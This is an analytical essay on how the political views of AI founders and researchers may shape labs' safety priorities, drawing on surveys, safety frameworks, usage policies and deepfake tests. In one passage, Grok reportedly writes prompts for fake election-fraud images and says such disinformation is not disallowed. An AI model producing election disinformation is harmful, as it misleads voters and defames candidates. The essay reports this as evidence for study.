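# How developers' political ideology shapes what AI companies treat as safety

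## What do "safety" and "political ideology" mean for an AI company?

AI safety is work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Every large AI company claims to do it, but the companies disagree about which harms count as safety issues and how much effort each deserves. Even the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, disagree. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). One possible explanation is that the people who found, run and staff these labs have political views about government, markets and free speech that shape what they see as a danger. Testing that idea requires careful definitions of both safety and political ideology.

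### The harms that companies count

Five kinds of harm recur in the companies' documents. Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Help with weapons means that a model gives someone the knowledge to make a weapon, such as a pathogen, that they could not have made alone. Both are catastrophic risks because the harm could be very large. Other misuse is anything else users do with a model that breaks the developer's rules, such as fraud, stalking or propaganda. Harmful or offensive content is output from the model itself, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. A company's rules about this content, and their enforcement, are called content moderation. Bias and other social harms are more diffuse, and include hiring tools that mark down one group of applicants, loss of privacy and loss of jobs.

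*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, instead sorts risks by cause. Its three classes, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises, are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A phone scam and a chemical weapon both count as malicious use, while loss of control is a malfunction, like ordinary unreliability.

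OpenAI sorts by severity instead, at least in its safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published document on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Most of what a content moderator deals with would fail on severity or novelty. OpenAI also tracked persuasion, a model's power to change people's minds, until April 2025, when it took persuasion out of the framework and left it to its rules for users.

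Political deepfakes fall under those rules. Suppose that, a week before an election, a user asks for a realistic video of a candidate confessing to taking bribes. The video would break at least three rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026): those against election interference, impersonation, and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is real. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, for SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) contains nothing on elections, but it also bars the video, as deceptive impersonation, defamation and portrayal in a false light, all under the heading of obeying the law.

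So OpenAI treats the video partly as a wrong to voters, while xAI treats it as a wrong to the candidate. The difference matters when an image shows no real person. OpenAI's election rule directly covers an image of an invented election worker stuffing a ballot box, but xAI would have to rely on a general ban on fabricating evidence or information to prohibit it.

Some evidence suggests that such gaps affect what models do. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, described a test of several chatbots. His team asked them for a hundred prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator to make fake evidence of election fraud. Most chatbots refused. Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote the prompts, and its answer included the remark that election disinformation was not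 a disallowed activity. Norden guessed that the remark came from the list of forbidden activities in xAI's published instructions to the model. In later runs, Grok still wrote the prompts but left out the remark. However, a written rule does not guarantee that a tool will follow it. Every image tool in the test, including OpenAI's, made at least some deceptive pictures.

### How wide should the definition be?

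Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the widest available definition, which they call the Safety Conception. It says that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect that many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but argue that researchers often work with a narrower one. Some follow a Catastrophic Conception, which holds that the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Others follow an Engineering Conception, which counts work only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

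They test all three conceptions against two criteria. A good definition should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and it should help reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first because much of the field's central work (making models robust to attack, training them on human preferences, interpreting their inner workings) concerns today's systems and has no special tie to catastrophe. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

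To judge definitions of safety by how well they reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. Before ranking, the second excludes projects that don't address catastrophic risks, and the third excludes projects that aren't engineering, so both lose some good projects. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow definition also lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

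One worry is that a wide definition of safety would draw money and attention away from preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophic risk would still come first wherever it prevents more harm, but not automatically. This answer seems too quick, because they compare a community that ranks projects well with two that handicap themselves, so the wide definition is almost certain to look better. Real funders and companies cannot measure expected harm precisely, especially for events that have never happened, so a separate budget for catastrophic risk may be a sensible guard against neglecting it.

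Another way to narrow the term is by intention. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system, and distinguishes it from security. The definitions sort the five kinds of harm roughly as follows.

| Kind of harm | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | *AI Safety vs. AI Security* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Counts | Counts | Counts |
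| Help with weapons | Counts | Counts | Belongs to security |
| Other misuse | Counts | Only on a very large scale | Belongs to security |
| Harmful or offensive content | Counts | Does not count | Only if nobody sought it |
| Bias and other social harms | Counts | Does not count | Counts if unintended |

Even the widest definition of safety leaves open which outcomes count as harmful, and this is where politics most plausibly enters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research takes it for granted that the outcome it tries to prevent is harmful. People agree on this about a pathogen but not about speech. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, points out that both OpenAI and Anthropic count a model's refusal to discuss certain political topics as a form of bias. He finds it hard to see why, unless one thinks of refusals as censorship,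 a complaint he associates with the contemporary right. One observer can therefore see a refusal as a safeguard while another sees it as a harm. For this reason, it is better to compare labs on each kind of harm separately than on a single safety score.

### Why one left-right score is not enough

Political ideology is a person's connected views on public questions. Americans usually place these views on a single scale from left to right, but at least four dimensions are relevant to AI companies: how much government should regulate business, how much it should redistribute income, where a person stands on social issues such as abortion or gay rights, and how freely people should be able to speak, both under the law and on platforms.

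A single left-right score can hide differences between people's political views. Suppose, for illustration, that each view is scored from −1, the position now usual on the American left, to +1, the position usual on the right. A founder who wants higher taxes on the rich and is liberal on social issues scores −1 on both. If the same founder also distrusts regulators and opposes most limits on speech, those views score +1 each, and the average is 0. A moderate who scores 0 on every dimension has the same average, but the two would probably react very differently to a bill that required a licence to train large models. Researchers have found much of the first founder's mix of views in surveys of American technology founders, who tend to favour redistribution and oppose regulation.

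The four dimensions also lead to different predictions. Views on regulation should relate most directly to a company's stance on new laws, and views on speech to its content moderation. It is much less clear which dimension, if any, should predict worry about losing control of AI, which was not clearly a left-wing or right-wing concern when these dimensions took shape.

### Three ways to measure it

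Surveys are the only method that can cover every dimension, because the researcher chooses the questions. Researchers typically ask whether respondents agree or disagree with several statements on a topic such as regulation, then average the answers into a scale. But founders and executives are hard to survey because they are few and busy, and those who do answer usually expect anonymity. A survey can therefore describe technology founders as a group, but seldom the head of a particular lab.

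Donations come with names attached. US law makes larger political contributions public, along with the donor's employer, and from these records the political scientist Adam Bonica developed the CFscore, a left-right score for donors and candidates estimated from who gives money to whom. In simplified form, a donor's score is the average of the recipients' scores, weighted by the amounts:

donor's score = (amount₁ × score₁ + amount₂ × score₂ + …) / (amount₁ + amount₂ + …)

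Someone who gives $3,000 to a candidate at −1.0 and $1,000 to a candidate at +0.6 gets a score of −0.6. The candidates' scores also depend on who gives to them, so the calculation alternates between donors and candidates until the scores stop changing. Because candidates for different offices raise money from the same general pool of contributors, Bonica can place them all on one scale, including judges.

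Bonica (2019), in *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?*, checked such scores against donors' answers to survey questions on policy. The scores predicted views on a wide range of issues and distinguished between donors within the same party, which a party label cannot do. They work less well for politicians, because they poorly predict how a politician votes compared with others in the same party. A larger limitation is that the scores leave out everyone who doesn't donate. Warner (2024), in *Toward an Ideological Common Space*, points out that relatively few citizens donate to candidates, so donors represent the public poorly. A lab's donors may represent its staff no better. A CFscore is also a single number, so it has the same problem as the invented founder above. An executive who gives equally to both parties to keep access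 to each would look like a centrist.

Voter registration records cover many people who never donate. In about 30 states, including California, voters can register with a party, and researchers can match the state's voter file to a list of employees. But the file shows only a party label, or none for the many voters who decline to choose one, and it omits everyone who cannot vote. That omission is serious for studies of AI companies because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. Those on temporary visas cannot legally donate to campaigns either, so donation records omit them too.

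### Where a priority leaves a trace

A company's priorities are as hard to observe directly as its politics, but outsiders can check indirect evidence of them. The best evidence would be how a lab divides its staff and computing power among different dangers, since both cost money, but labs rarely publish this. Published research is easier to count, although a lab may not publish all its work.

Safety frameworks contain thresholds, the points at which a lab promises to hold a model back or add protections, and outsiders can see when a threshold changes. OpenAI had once said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided when OpenAI changed its policy in April 2025, with some praising clearer risk categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voicing concern. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI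 also promised to keep publishing its test findings with each frontier release, which anyone can check. However, new laws make it harder to infer a lab's motives from what it publishes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and what a lab publishes to comply with the law is weak evidence of its founders' convictions.

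A model's refusal rate, the share of requests of a given kind that it declines, measures its behaviour rather than its developer's promises. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, a journalism institute, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok refused none of the fifteen, though it failed to depict one of them, the New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani, accurately. ChatGPT allowed about half, while Sora, a video app, was highly restricted. ChatGPT and Sora were both made by OpenAI under the same leaders, so the leaders' politics cannot explain the difference between the two products.

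Refusal rates also depend on the prompts and the test date. In October 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons instead of realistic fakes. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six generators in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found that only one company's had really improved. Yet within a week, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Comparisons between labs are meaningful only if the prompts are the same and the tests are close together in time.

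Usage policies, the rules a company sets for its users, are public and easy to compare, as the deepfake case showed. A company's positions on laws are public too, but one also has to check whom those laws would burden. OpenAI backs two federal bills on deceptive AI content, and Bernard observes that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce it.

An outsider could try to predict a lab's thresholds, refusal rates and other traces from what they know about its products, customers, size and legal duties. The question is whether adding the politics of its founders, executives and staff, dimension by dimension, improves that prediction. A match between a founder's views and a lab's rules does not settle this, because the lab's business might have led to the same rules. Statistics alone cannot settle it either, because with five labs and four dimensions of ideology,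 a regression can fit almost any pattern perfectly. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from other industries and from changes inside a single company over time.

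## What do technology founders believe about regulation, redistribution and speech?

No published survey covers the political views of the people who run the frontier labs. The nearest substitute is a February 2017 survey of American technology founders. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, used it to test whether rich people from the same industry share distinctive political views. They argue that this can happen because of predispositions, which are lasting values or attitudes, such as trust in markets, that shape a person's views on many policies. If an industry attracts people with similar predispositions, those who get rich in it will tend to agree with one another and may disagree with people who got rich in finance or law.

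### The 2017 survey

Broockman and colleagues took a random sample of 8,499 people listed as founders or chief executives in 2013 on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people in them. They ran small exploratory surveys on some of them, then registered their hypotheses and planned tests before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to adjust a theory to fit the results. For the main survey, they approached a separate group of 4,245 people and received 691 responses (16%). They dropped 88 respondents who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company of about 100 employees. Founders whose companies had shut down were less likely to answer, probably because their email addresses no longer worked.

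In the same week, the researchers surveyed 1,152 political donors, with extra weight on the top 1% of givers, and 1,636 members of the public. The timing means differences between the groups cannot come from reactions to different news.

Researchers who surveyed technology founders predicted their views in four policy areas. They expected founders to be liberal on social issues because founders would be low in authoritarianism, a preference for obedience over independence that the survey measured with questions about raising children. They expected founders to be cosmopolitan and therefore to favour trade and immigration. They also expected founders to support redistribution because they would be low in racial resentment, and earlier research had found that Americans' views on welfare depend heavily on their attitudes to the minorities they imagine receiving it. The researchers expected founders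 to differ from other Democrats only on regulation, since people who start companies tend to think well of markets and entrepreneurs.

For each area the researchers averaged several answers into a scale from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). The social scale covered same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control and the death penalty. The globalism scale covered trade, immigration and attention to problems overseas, while the redistribution scale covered universal healthcare, taxes on high incomes and spending on the poor. The regulation scale combined more varied questions, on whether government should regulate Uber like taxis and gig workers like other workers, whether it is too hard to fire people, whether regulation of business does more harm than good, and what rules should apply to drones, self-driving cars and internet companies.

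### Light regulation, high taxes

Among the founders, 61.3% identified with the Democratic Party and 14.1% with the Republicans, and 75.2% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, against 8.8% for Donald Trump. On social issues they were as liberal as Democratic donors, with 96% supporting same-sex marriage. They also favoured redistribution at their own expense, with 83% supporting higher taxes on incomes above $1 million and 82% supporting universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes.

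On regulation, technology founders scored 0.15 points more conservative than Republicans in the general public, and close to Republican donors. They differed most from their party on labour rules. Among founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, whereas most Democratic donors and voters wanted it to be harder. Similarly, 74% of founders wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors.

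Averages on separate scales could not show whether the same founders favoured redistribution and opposed regulation. Broockman and colleagues therefore also asked each person to choose among four statements that combined the two issues.

| Closest to own view | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) | Millionaires (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
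| Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Regulate lightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, do not tax the wealthy for them | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Regulate lightly, do not tax the wealthy for them | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% | 28.8% |

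So most founders held both views at once. Only 23.5% said they would like a society where government provides nothing except defence and policing, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors, although commentators often call the founders' politics libertarian.

Founders accepted taxes, which move money after a company has earned it, but resisted unions and limits on firing, which change who makes decisions inside the company. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Gregory Ferenstein, the journalist among the three researchers, interpreted this combination to mean that founders care more about raising living standards than about reducing inequality. He reported that 80% of founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth.

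### Is it only self-interest?

A simpler explanation is that regulation costs founders money. Broockman and colleagues first checked whether wealth, education or geography could account for the difference, and found that none of these could. Millionaires in the public were friendlier to regulation than founders were, and the gaps remained when the researchers compared people within the same areas. These checks did not rule out commercial interest, so the researchers ran several more tests.

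In one survey experiment, a random half of each sample read about Uber raising its fares when demand is high, and the other half read about florists raising prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's increase fair and 96% called the florists' increase fair, while majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair. The founders' approval therefore extended beyond technology companies, though they might still have been defending the freedom of any business to set its own prices, an interest they share with florists. A person can also think a price is fair and still want regulators to watch the seller closely.

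A second experiment asked respondents how much they agreed with a standard survey statement, that government regulation of business "does more harm than good". For some respondents, the technology, financial or pharmaceutical industry replaced "business". The average answers, calculated from the published regression coefficients, are on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more agreement.

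| Industry named | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| Technology | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Finance | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Naming technology raised founders' opposition to regulation by 0.28, but it raised that of Democratic donors by 0.46, and most donors have no technology company to protect. Broockman and colleagues infer that founders were not giving their own industry special treatment. That seems right, but the same results give less support to the wider claim that founders dislike regulation everywhere, because founders were less opposed than ordinary Democrats to regulating finance and pharmaceuticals. Part of the reason may be that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. In the same public sample, 43.8% of Democrats endorsed the minimal state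 described in the libertarian question, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% who chose to tax the wealthy for social programmes.

A third test avoided this problem by asking whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in six areas. Three involved technology (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three did not (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). The researchers coded the answers from 0 for an increase to 1 for a decrease, and estimated:

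opposition = 0.200 + 0.083 × founder + 0.053 × technology + 0.012 × founder × technology

Here "founder" is 1 for founders and 0 for Democratic donors and voters, and "technology" is 1 for the three technology areas. Outside technology, founders scored 0.283 and the other Democrats 0.200, a gap of 0.083. Within technology, the scores were 0.348 and 0.253, a gap of 0.095. The difference between the two gaps, 0.012, is the last coefficient (the interaction), which measures how much more founders resist regulation, relative to the other Democrats, when it affects their own industry. If founders were only protecting that industry, the gap outside technology should have been near zero and the interaction large.

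The interaction's standard error is 0.016, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.04. The upper end would be half the size of the main gap, so the test limits how much of the gap industry self-interest could explain but doesn't rule it out. A peer reviewer suggested the test, which was not in the registered plan. Some technology companies also sell financial or health products, so those industries are an imperfect contrast.

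Founders were more conservative on regulation than other Democrats, but on average they still leaned towards more of it. On a scale where 0.5 means leaving regulation as it is and lower scores mean adding to it, they averaged well below 0.5, even for technology. Their average position on drones, self-driving cars and internet data was between keeping the existing rules and adding to them. A founder who dislikes labour law may still accept rules for a product that could hurt someone.

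Questions about unions gave a similar result to those about florists. The researchers asked each founder about either private-sector or public-sector unions, chosen at random. Of those asked about private-sector unions, 76% wanted them to have less influence. For public-sector unions the figure was 72%, even though a union of teachers or police officers cannot organise a start-up's staff.

The last comparison was with people who had no company. In March 2018 Broockman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, the university that produces the most technology founders. Among computer science majors, 57% chose light regulation with redistribution, close to the founders' figure, compared with 39% of biology majors. Computer science students also resembled founders in thinking it fair for florists or Uber to raise prices.

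This makes it hard to argue that running a company explains the whole pattern, and it suggests that people who already hold these views tend to enter the industry. The researchers concede that the students may have had their future careers in mind, though students thinking only of their future wealth would probably not have supported taxing it. Teachers and classmates may also have influenced the students, who had already chosen their subject when they answered. On unions, computer science students resembled other Democrats, so the founders' hostility to unions may have developed later, when they had employees.

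### What running a business does to its owner

Neil Malhotra, another of the three researchers, has since found evidence for that kind of change among small business owners. *The Politics of Small Business Owners* (Malhotra, Margalit and Shi, 2025) compared 701 owners, drawn from the recipients of a federal pandemic loan scheme and surveyed in early 2024, with 1,586 Americans who had never owned a business. Owners with employees were 17.7 percentage points closer to the Republican end of a party scale, or 10.2 points after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. Owners who worked alone did not differ from the public.

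The researchers then asked whether personality could explain this. A trait can do so only if owners have more of it than other people and it predicts party. Owners were more willing to take risks and more individualistic, but neither trait predicted party. Belief in the value of hard work did predict Republican identification, but owners did not hold it more strongly than others. Conservative views on regulation met both conditions. Once the researchers accounted for those views, owners with employees were no longer more Republican than anyone else.

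Two comparisons among owners support the same conclusion. People who had taken over a business were 17.6 points more Republican than non-owners, while those who had started one were only 6.2 points more so. If business attracts conservatives, the founders should lean further right than people who inherited a firm or took it over, because founders chose to start one. Current owners were also 11.7 points more Republican than non-owners, while former owners were just 2.2 points more so. These gaps shrank considerably after adjustment for personal characteristics, and voting intention did not clearly differ between people who had started a business and people who had taken one over.

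Malhotra and colleagues compared doctors with one another to hold occupation constant. Those who practised alone, and so probably owned the practice, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be registered Republicans than other doctors, after adjustment for specialty, age and similar factors.

They call the work descriptive because researchers can't randomly assign people to own businesses. Only 0.32% of the owners they invited completed the survey, although they weighted the answers to match the loan records. People who inherit a firm have often grown up around its owner and may have learned their politics at home. The regulation index combines opinions about policy with reports of how regulation affects the respondent's own work, so a gap between owners and everyone else is unsurprising.

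The founder survey and the small-business survey are compatible. Students' views on pricing suggest that people have some trust in markets before they start a company, and the answers on unions suggest that having employees adds to it. Broockman and colleagues allow for both effects. It matters a good deal for AI companies which effect is larger, because if running a company creates distrust of regulators, a lab leader's distrust may result from the lab's commercial position. Evidence of a person's views from before they led a lab is therefore more informative than anything they say afterwards.

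The same question is still open for technology employees. *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, describes a study that uses a long-running German survey to follow the same people from before university into their careers. Differences in views that exist before people enter the field indicate selection, while later changes are more likely to come from socialisation, the gradual influence of education and colleagues.

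### How far the 2017 results apply to AI

Few of the founders were building AI. Their names came from a 2013 list, compiled two years before OpenAI was founded, and a company of 100 people does not face the same pressures as a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing. The regulation questions were about taxis, firing workers and drones. None covered whether developers should have to test a product for catastrophic risk before selling it, and a general dislike of regulation may not predict founders' views on that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur survey on regulatory threats to emerging technologies* found that entrepreneurs think some rules help innovation, such as those that let informed users consent to a risky technology.

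The data are also almost ten years old. *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself 'politically homeless'* (Lutz, 2025) describes how several prominent founders have since moved towards the Republicans, so the party figures from 2017 are probably out of date. It is unknown whether founders' views on taxes and regulation also moved, because nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

At least one leader of a frontier lab has described a similar outlook. On 4 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he believed in "techno-capitalism". Ma (2025) reported in *Musk forms the America Party and Sam Altman backs 'techno-capitalism'* that Altman wanted to encourage people to make a great deal of money and also to "find ways to widely distribute wealth". He thought neither would work for long without the other. He said the Democrats had lost their way, and that he would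 rather hear how candidates would give everyone what billionaires have than how they would eliminate billionaires.

Altman's remarks resemble the views of the founders who put growth first and then wanted to share the proceeds, but they are vaguer than the founders' survey answers. He named no tax or programme, so his remarks are compatible both with high taxes on the rich and with private schemes that would leave those taxes alone. The quoted passages do not mention regulation, the issue that set founders apart from other Democrats in 2017. He was also writing in public, as the head of a company with a large stake in how politicians see wealth from AI, whereas the founders were answering a survey.

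### The missing evidence on speech

None of the four scales measured views on speech. Their social questions came from older American disputes, and a founder who supports same-sex marriage could want a platform either to remove insults against gay people or to leave them up. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023), Malhotra suggested that many technology leaders had come to resent the left's objections to unrestricted speech, but he called this a conjecture and said he had no survey evidence for it.

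Later research has not filled the gap. For *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey approached the 100 richest people in technology but obtained only one interview, so they analysed public writing, including 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English. These 30 used words connected with merit in about twice as many tweets as a random sample of American users. But the method counts words without regard to context. The merit list included "great", "value" and "plus", which are common in advertising, and the democracy list included "conference" and "convention", which can also refer to industry events. The counts therefore cannot show whether these billionaires think platforms should remove false claims about elections.

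Surveys of employees are more informative about general values. Selling and Strimling found American technology workers to be liberal and hostile to established institutions. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, they concluded that companies have strong reasons to heed these values because skilled staff are hard to replace. Selling went further in the institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism*, giving ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example of workers' values entering a product. This is plausible, but a survey of workers' opinions does not test it, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid offensive answers.

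Be'ery and Epstein (2025) found in *The high-tech elite?* that software developers in Europe valued openness to change and individual freedom more than other professionals did. Other technology staff, such as support and testing workers, resembled managers and professionals in other sectors. A company's tech workers are therefore not a single political group.

The closest study to this subject is Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). In mid-2024 they surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley, of whom about 52% called themselves left-leaning and 14% right-leaning. 81% said the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced the design of their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. Nearly 90% of those at social media companies said they had seen political or ideological bias put into algorithms or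 content.

These are developers' perceptions, and Miklian and Hoelscher say their sample does not represent all developers. Developers may attribute a decision to a founder's beliefs when the founder made it for profit, and people can disagree about whether a moderation rule is biased or reasonable. The researchers did not ask what speech the developers themselves would allow. When asked what they would do under pressure to build something that restricted people's freedoms, such as a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% of the developers said they would build it.

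No survey found so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, asks technology founders how freely people should be able to speak on platforms or to a chatbot. Claims about how lab leaders' views on speech shape their models therefore have to rely on their public statements and how they have run other companies, which are weaker evidence than the confidential survey answers available on taxes and regulation.

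## Do AI researchers' politics predict which risks they worry about?

Founders set a lab's direction, but researchers do much of the work of determining whether a model is dangerous. The most detailed figures on researchers' politics come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The questions covered whether an AI system could ever have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain, and what developers and governments should do about it. None compared loss of control with fraud or bias, so the answers are only indirect evidence about safety priorities.

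### A left-leaning profession

The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. Of those who gave their sector, 78% worked at universities, so few can have worked at a frontier lab. They placed themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). By the published counts, 69.5% chose a point left of the middle, 14.4% the middle and 16.1% a point to the right, compared with 44.3%, 18.3% and 37.3% of the public. Only 2.6% of the researchers chose 8 or more, compared with 19% of the public. About half of the researchers were originally from Asia and only 15% from North America, so they may not all have meant the same thing by "left".

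Dreksler and colleagues then ran regressions to estimate how age, gender, religiosity, political position and frequency of generative AI use each related to people's answers when the other characteristics stayed the same. Among the public, people further to the right were less supportive of immediately regulating AI with subjective experience, and more supportive of never regulating it. Dreksler and colleagues mention no such link among researchers, but they describe only some of their significant results.

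Researchers' politics were related to their views on whose interests deserve protection. Those further to the right were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses, and this link was much stronger among researchers than among the public. They were less supportive of protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience. But politics did not predict when researchers, or the public, expected such systems to exist. Politics may therefore predict worry about bias better than worry about losing control of AI, because worry about bias depends more on a judgment about who is being wronged, while worry about losing control rests largely on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

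These regressions were exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Comparing five characteristics with fourteen statements about governance and danger takes 70 tests in each group, and at the usual 5% threshold about three or four would show a link by chance alone. Chance seems to explain why women researchers were more likely than men both to want regulation now and to want none ever.

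The absence of a reported link among researchers is weak evidence too, because they differ less from one another politically. Ignoring the other characteristics, the uncertainty in a regression coefficient is roughly:

standard error = spread of answers / (spread of political positions × √number of people)

For the statement that governments should regulate now, this gives 1.35 / (1.97 × √253), or 0.043, for researchers and 1.27 / (2.96 × √372), or 0.022, for the public. A link between politics and views on regulation would therefore have to be about twice as strong among researchers as among the public to be detected.

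Researchers split almost evenly on regulating now, with 41% in favour and 40% against. Only about 30% of the sample were in the centre or on the right, so even if all of them were against it, at least one researcher in ten was probably left of centre and also against it. The true share is likely higher.

### Does knowing the arguments matter more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined a different possible predictor, familiarity with safety research. He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several ideas from the field, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of an intelligent agent to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever its final goal. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising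 AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

Most of the researchers surveyed knew little about scalable oversight or instrumental convergence, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the ideas tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The more people knew about instrumental convergence, the less they thought that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared).

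Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. It could equally be that people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it. His own experiment gives some support to this second explanation. He gave each participant one of four short texts, including a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few pages may be too little to change an expert's mind, but one might expect a larger effect if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism.

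The sample also mixes two quite different groups. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they were very familiar with the ideas and very worried. There seem to have been only seven of them, since their average scores are all multiples of one seventh. Field did not ask about politics, so nobody can use his data to test whether familiarity predicts concern better than ideology does.

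He also found that beliefs about AI came in clusters. Experts who saw AI as a tool that people can control tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group also tended to want AI that outperforms the best human scientists sooner than the second group did. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so many people do not fit neatly into either cluster.

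### People who chose to work on the problem

Two surveys from 2024 recorded both the politics and the priorities of people already involved with AI risk. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself. They also surveyed about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. A separate 2024 survey of that movement drew 2,078 responses.

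| Group | Left or centre-left | Centre, libertarian or other | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 69.5% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| US public | 44.3% | 18.3% | 37.3% |
| Effective altruists (larger survey) | 70% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Alignment researchers | about 55% | about 42% | about 3% |

The surveys worded their questions differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little, but there are clearly almost no conservatives. Only four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative, too few to show whether conservatives in the field worry about different risks.

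Alignment researchers reported valuing liberty more and compassion less than effective altruists did, although more than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. In a statistical model that Berg and colleagues used to predict who supported a pause, a person's liberty score was the best single predictor. The published result does not show whether higher scores went with more or less support, and a model fitted to so few people can easily mislead.

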